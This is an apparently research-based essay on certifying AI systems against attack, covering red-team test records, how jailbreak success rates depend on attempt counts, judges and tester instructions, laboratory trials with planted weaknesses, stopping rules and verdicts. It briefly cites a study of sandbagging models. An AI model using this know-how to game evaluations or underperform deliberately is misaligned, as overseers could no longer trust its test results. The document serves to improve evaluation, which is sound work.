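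Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Those examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers over the bank, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of access would remove much of that dependence, and a government that provided them could require the same terms at every company.

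## Recording how thorough the test was and reaching a verdict

The certifier needs to know how hard the testers tried, whoever they are. A second laboratory can judge an unsuccessful attack only from the test records, so these records matter most when the product passes.

### What the test file should contain

Common Criteria (2022) offers a starting point by requiring evaluators to list the weaknesses they suspect, give a reason for each one they drop, and state how they identified each one they confirm, such as from a publication or their own knowledge. They also report the approach, depth and results of their attacks. However, the final report only has to give other evaluators "some insight" into this work and need not reproduce individual test steps. A tailored attack on an AI system needs a more detailed record, because one wrong setting can make a sound attack appear ineffective.

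Tramèr and colleagues' account of breaking thirteen defences is a better model, because they described the work in the order it happened and did not rewrite the account once they knew the answer. A certification scheme could ask for a similar account, along with the items in the table.

| Item | What to record | What a second laboratory can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Permitted changes, the attacker's goal and the rule for counting a success | Apply the same rule |
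| Access | Everything the tester could see or use, and anything the provider refused | Review it |
| System version | A preserved copy of the model, its defences and its settings | Test the same system |
| Tester's brief | The full instructions | Review or reuse them |
| Hypotheses | Each suspected weakness, and why the tester pursued or dropped it | Review them |
| Attacks tried | Code, settings and random seeds for every attack, including abandoned ones | Rerun them, usually with a similar result |
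| Successful inputs | The exact altered images or token sequences, with the system's outputs | Replay them exactly |
| Effort | Expert hours, queries and computing time for each attack | Review it against the time stamps in the logs |
| Stopping | The rule agreed in advance and the actual reason for stopping | Review it |

Exact replay works only on the preserved version of the model. Even then, different graphics cards may round numbers differently, so an image that barely fools the model on one machine may not fool it on another. Testers can avoid most disputes over such differences by storing images that fool the model by a clear margin.

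A reviewer can look for gaps in a tester's reasoning, even though they can't repeat it. For example, the tester may have no hypothesis about a component that affects the model's answer, or may have abandoned an attack after one run with default settings. Either would be a good reason to ask for more work.

Software can collect much of the file automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that logs the prompt, reply, scores, timing and model identifier for every attack, then turns the logs into "findings", each describing one weakness. A certifier should ask for the logs as well as the findings, because the findings leave out the attacks that failed. Software can't record why a tester gave up on an idea, so the tester should write that down the same day.

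The file should also show whether the tester kept to the threat model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) advises red teams to define the threat model as specifically as possible, follow it closely, and test the whole system instead of the model alone. If a tester bypassed a login or an input filter to save time, the second laboratory needs to know.

### When success rates are comparable

Certifiers will want to compare attack success rates between applicants, or between two versions of a product. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, for such comparisons, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing and the test must measure them accurately.

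A published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. They generated one reply per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, sampling eight replies under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words. They then picked the most promising of the 392 and counted a success if it was harmful.

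If each reply has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392. The gap between 31% and 89% may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the method. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, although with a different judge.

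The number of attempts can also decide a verdict. Suppose a requirement allows an attack success rate of at most 20%, and each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply. The system passes easily with one attempt per request, but with 50 attempts the expected rate is about 39% and it fails. The requirement has to specify the number of attempts, and the file has to show that the tester made them.

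The second condition, accurate measurement, depends largely on the judge. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. On one system, the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although both are equally easy to attack.

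Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that changing the judge could reverse which of two models appeared easier to attack. They applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under GCG attack. One judge found Llama 2 easier to attack (4.4% against 1.9%), although this difference could be chance. Another found Llama 3 easier (7.7% against 3.5%). One of the researchers labelled all the replies by hand and found similar rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The measured success rate also depended on the cutoff, falling from 4.6% to 1.3% when the team counted only the top score on a five-point scale instead of any score from 3 upwards. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports the same dependence on the judge in automated scanning tools.

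Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harmful and reporting the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. A certification file should also keep every reply so that a second laboratory can judge them again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough for their case study.

### The tester's brief as part of the method

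A tester's findings also depend on the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with PAIR, and the team ran these against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

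| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, or as one specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect could be much larger for a single model. Against GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named the harm broadly and 5.3% when they named one specific harm. With a maximum rate of 10%, the model would have failed under the broad instructions and passed under the specific ones.

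The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, the only features the team deliberately varied, than for the examples and definitions. Those came with the five original texts, so some other difference between the texts could explain their apparent effects. The attacker was also a language model following instructions written for people, and human testers may react differently. Together, the measured features of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

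Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the testers were given. That seems a little strong for a failing result, since a working attack remains valid whatever the tester was told. The conclusion is right for a pass, because testers who were never asked to look for a harm can't show that it is absent. If the exact instructions are too dangerous to share, the team suggests describing them along thirteen dimensions, such as length, use of examples, required expertise and time limits.

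A scheme could use one standard brief for every applicant, but the brief should let the evaluator choose the strategy. It can set the attacker's goal, the limits and the rule for counting successes without suggesting particular attacks.

### An illustration: the traffic-sign classifier

The following case is fictional. A company submits a classifier that recognises traffic signs. To pass, it must keep at least 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. Under the fixed procedure it keeps 62%, and the laboratory calculates a 95% interval:

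$$0.62\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{1000}}\approx0.62\pm0.03$$

An expert then has 25 working days to design attacks for this classifier. Robust accuracy falls to 31%, again plus or minus about three points.

The first interval ran from 59% to 65%, yet the true robust accuracy is probably no higher than 34%. The laboratory calculated the interval correctly, but it covers only how far the figure would be likely to move if the laboratory ran the same attack on another 1,000 images of the same kind. It does not allow for attacks that nobody tried. Testing 100,000 images would have narrowed the interval to about 0.3 points either side of roughly 62%. A test report should therefore name the attack next to the interval and state that the interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

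The company repairs the classifier and submits a new version. The expert spends another 25 days on it, and the best attack leaves its accuracy at 55%. The certifier can't calculate from these 1,000 images how likely it is that a better attack exists, but can get some evidence by testing the laboratory itself.

### Testing the laboratory with planted weaknesses

Planted weaknesses can test a laboratory as well as an attack. Suppose the certification body gives the laboratory ten classifiers, each with a different hidden weakness, and the laboratory finds all ten. If its true detection rate is $d$ and the trials are independent, it would do this with probability $d^{10}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%:

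$$d^{10}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=0.05^{1/10}\approx0.74$$

A perfect score in ten trials therefore supports a claim of only about 74%. If the laboratory had missed one, the bound would be about 61%. To support a claim of 90%, it would have to find 29 out of 29.

The certifier can use the bound in Kaur's formula for updating the odds. If the certifier initially gave the repaired classifier a 50% chance of having a serious weakness, a clean result from a laboratory with a 74% detection rate would lower that to about 21%.

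Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a trial of this kind on an AI auditor. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed these with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, examined each one three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (95% interval 80% to 99%). The lower limit would have been about 88% if all 72 runs had been independent, but three runs on one model provide less information than one run on each of three models. Similarly, ten planted weaknesses that all rely on vanishing gradients would provide much less information than ten different ones.

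The trial was also blinded. Liu and Yang fixed the list of flaws and the judging rules before the first run, and the instructions never mentioned planted flaws. In a final check, they found and removed error messages that exposed the layer of code that added the flaws. Including clean models helped too, because an auditor who knows that every system has a flaw can keep searching until one turns up. They also showed why false alarms should be counted, since 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check failed the check. False alarms should be a smaller problem for attacks on image classifiers, where replaying the attack exposes them.

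Liu and Yang wrote a simple script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it. A laboratory that can guess which kinds of flaw the certification body tends to plant will likewise do better in the trial than in its ordinary work.

Results on planted weaknesses may not carry over to natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, programs that look for software bugs by trying huge numbers of inputs. In tcpdump, a tool that analyses network traffic, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of the 28 known natural ones. Across all the programs tested, they missed all 50 natural bugs, despite more than 80 years of processor time. The planted bugs tended to be in parts of the code that the fuzzers reached easily.

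The 74% bound therefore applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones. To make them more realistic, the certification body could copy the mechanisms of real defences that took experts a long time to break, and add some unpublished ones. It could also record weaknesses that outsiders later find in products the laboratory has passed.

Each trial has to use new weaknesses because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, people cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. For the same reason, only reports made before the laboratory learns the answers should count. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives little weight to several promising methods because the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming.

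The time needed for trials is a serious obstacle. Ten trials of 25 working days each would take 250 days, more than a year's work for one evaluator. The certification body could spread the trials over several years and disguise them as ordinary applications, which would also show how the laboratory works when it doesn't expect a trial. But the detection rate applies to the people who did the work, so the laboratory might need new trials if its best attacker left.

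### When to stop

The stopping point for a test should be set before the tester sees any results, because otherwise the tester's incentives could determine the verdict. Security certification already uses fixed time limits. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a catalogue entry for the European standard EN 17640, lists time-boxed certification among the standard's uses.

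Attacks may stop improving only because the tester hasn't yet had the right idea, so ending a test at a plateau can miss a serious weakness. Suppose the expert had reduced the first traffic-sign classifier's accuracy to 58% by day 6 and 57% by day 11, then found the decisive weakness on day 14. A rule that ended the test after five days with less than two points of progress would have stopped it on day 11, and the classifier would have passed.

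A better rule would let the test end early once the tester has stored enough successful attacks to fail the product, since further work could only lower its robust accuracy. A pass should still require the full 25 days, at least one serious attack on every component that affects the answer, and evidence that the attacks worked as intended. If an attack is still improving on the last day, the rule could allow up to five more days.

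For a language model, the rule also needs a limit on queries, because the chance of at least one false success grows with every attempt. Someone should check the decisive replies by hand before the tester stops and reports that the model failed.

### Choosing the verdict

A simple choice between pass and fail hides how different the evidence for each can be.

| Verdict | What it means | What it needs |
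|---|---|---|
| Pass | No permitted attack brings the product below the required level | A mathematical guarantee that covers the threat model |
| Pass against a stated attacker and effort | A competent tester with this access and effort did not bring it below that level | A complete test file from a laboratory with a known detection record |
| Fail | Known attacks bring it below that level | Enough successful inputs that another laboratory can replay |
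| No verdict | The test was too weak to decide | A record of what went wrong, such as missing access or a broken attack |

For most AI products, the strongest positive verdict that a laboratory can justify is a pass against a stated attacker and effort. Common Criteria already works this way, with its grades of attacker. The certificate for the repaired traffic-sign classifier might state:

> Version 2 had 55% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The required minimum was 50%. The evaluator had the weights, code and design documents and spent 25 working days on tailored attacks.

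The certificate could also include the laboratory's record of finding planted weaknesses in trials. Buyers may find these details harder to use than a plain "pass", but a pass alone would suggest that nobody can break the classifier, which the test cannot show.

Results close to the limit need a further rule, because a product that scores exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance that its true score is below it. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, explain how to use a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the result needed to pass. With a limit of 50% and a guard band of three points, the classifier passes at 53% or more. Between 50% and 53% it gets a conditional pass, between 47% and 50% a conditional fail, and below 47% a fail. The repaired version scored 55%, so it passes.

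ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the test, because a different guard band can change the verdict. But a guard band allows only for measured uncertainty, such as that from the choice of images. The first version of the classifier scored 62% under the fixed procedure and would have passed with a guard band of three or even ten points.

The report should also list attacks that work but fall outside the verdict because they take too much effort. FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification body wrote *Scheme Note 22*, requires evaluators to report such weaknesses only if exploiting them takes an attacker one grade above the certified level. An AI scheme should require evaluators to report every such attack they find, because a difficult attack can become easy as soon as someone publishes a script for it.

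### Disputes between laboratories

Suppose another laboratory tests the first traffic-sign classifier and reports 57% instead of 31%. Both figures are upper bounds on the classifier's robust accuracy, so they do not contradict each other. The lower figure stands if the preserved version still misclassifies the stored images when the second laboratory replays them.

Replaying an attack is usually enough to show whether it works. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or altered images to the designers of all thirteen defences they attacked. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

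Disagreements about what counts as a failure are harder to resolve. For example, two laboratories may disagree about whether a language model's reply is harmful. The scheme could send disputed replies to a panel that does not know which laboratory or product they came from. If a laboratory breaks a product after 60 days, the provider may object that the product was certified to resist only 25 days' work. The certificate is still accurate, but anyone who gets hold of the attack may be able to repeat it in an hour, so the certifier should reassess the product.

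The AI Act partly provides for appeals. Its provision on certificates (European Commission, *Article 44*) requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. Under Article 37 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. One missed attack would be a weak reason for doubt, since any expert can miss something, but repeatedly missing weaknesses that well-known techniques expose would be a much stronger one.

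These procedures depend on the test file still being available. Under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, if a notified body loses its designation, national authorities must take steps to preserve its files and make them available to other authorities on request. A scheme should extend this duty to the preserved model, because stored attacks are of little use without it.

### Keeping working attacks confidential

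A complete test file contains everything an attacker needs, so different readers should get different parts. The public can see the threat model, the access the testers had, the effort they spent, the results and a general description of the weaknesses. The certifier and any appeal panel need the whole file. The provider needs the successful inputs so it can repair the product and challenge the verdict.

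Once the provider has those inputs, it can train the next version to resist them specifically, which makes them a poor test of the repair. The evaluator should design a new attack for the repaired version and use the old inputs only as a first check.

Secrecy also makes it easier for someone to alter the file unnoticed. To make changes detectable, the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day the test ends. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Years later, an appeal panel can confirm that it has the original file by computing the hash again. Publishing the hash reveals nothing useful about the attacks.

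Certifiers have to share some information, or a provider could take a rejected product to a less skilled laboratory. Article 45 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to inform others that assess the same types of system about negative results, and to keep the information they obtain confidential (SpringLex, 2024). A notified body could warn the others that a particular defence hides its gradient and still withhold the attack code. If the same weakness affects products from several companies, the laboratory should also warn those companies before it publishes any details.

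### Expiry and retesting

Under European Commission rules in Article 44, certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in the regulated products of Annex I and at most four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III. Notified bodies can extend them after a reassessment. These limits are long for a defence that one new paper could break. A scheme could give a classifier with an unfamiliar defence a one-year certificate and a conventional adversarially trained model a longer one.

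Some events should lead to a new test before the certificate expires. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends repeating red teaming in cycles, especially after a structural revision of the system. But full retesting after every small update would be expensive, so the retest should depend on what has changed.

| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| A change that leaves the model and its defences alone, such as a new menu | Confirm that the system gives the same outputs on a stored set of inputs |
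| Retraining with the same defence | Run the fixed procedure and the stored attack programs again, then a short tailored test |
| A new or altered defence | Carry out the full tailored test |
| A newly published attack | Adapt the attack to the certified version and run it |

After a company retrains its model, the laboratory should rerun the attack programs, not just replay the stored images. Those images were fitted to the old weights, and many may stop working even if the new model has the same weakness. If the company retrained the traffic-sign classifier and only 100 of the 690 images that had broken the first version still fooled the new one, that would be weak evidence of robustness. The stored programs can compute new images for the new weights, and this takes only computing time.

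When a new attack is published, the certifier can first search the test file. If the evaluator already tried the same idea properly and recorded why it failed, a brief check may be enough. If nobody considered it, the laboratory should test the preserved version promptly. Suppose a new attack reduces the repaired traffic-sign classifier from 55% to 40%, and the notified body that certified it under the AI Act concludes that it no longer meets the requirements. The body would have to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the company fixed the problem by a deadline the body set. The fix would alter the defence, so the new version would need a full tailored test.
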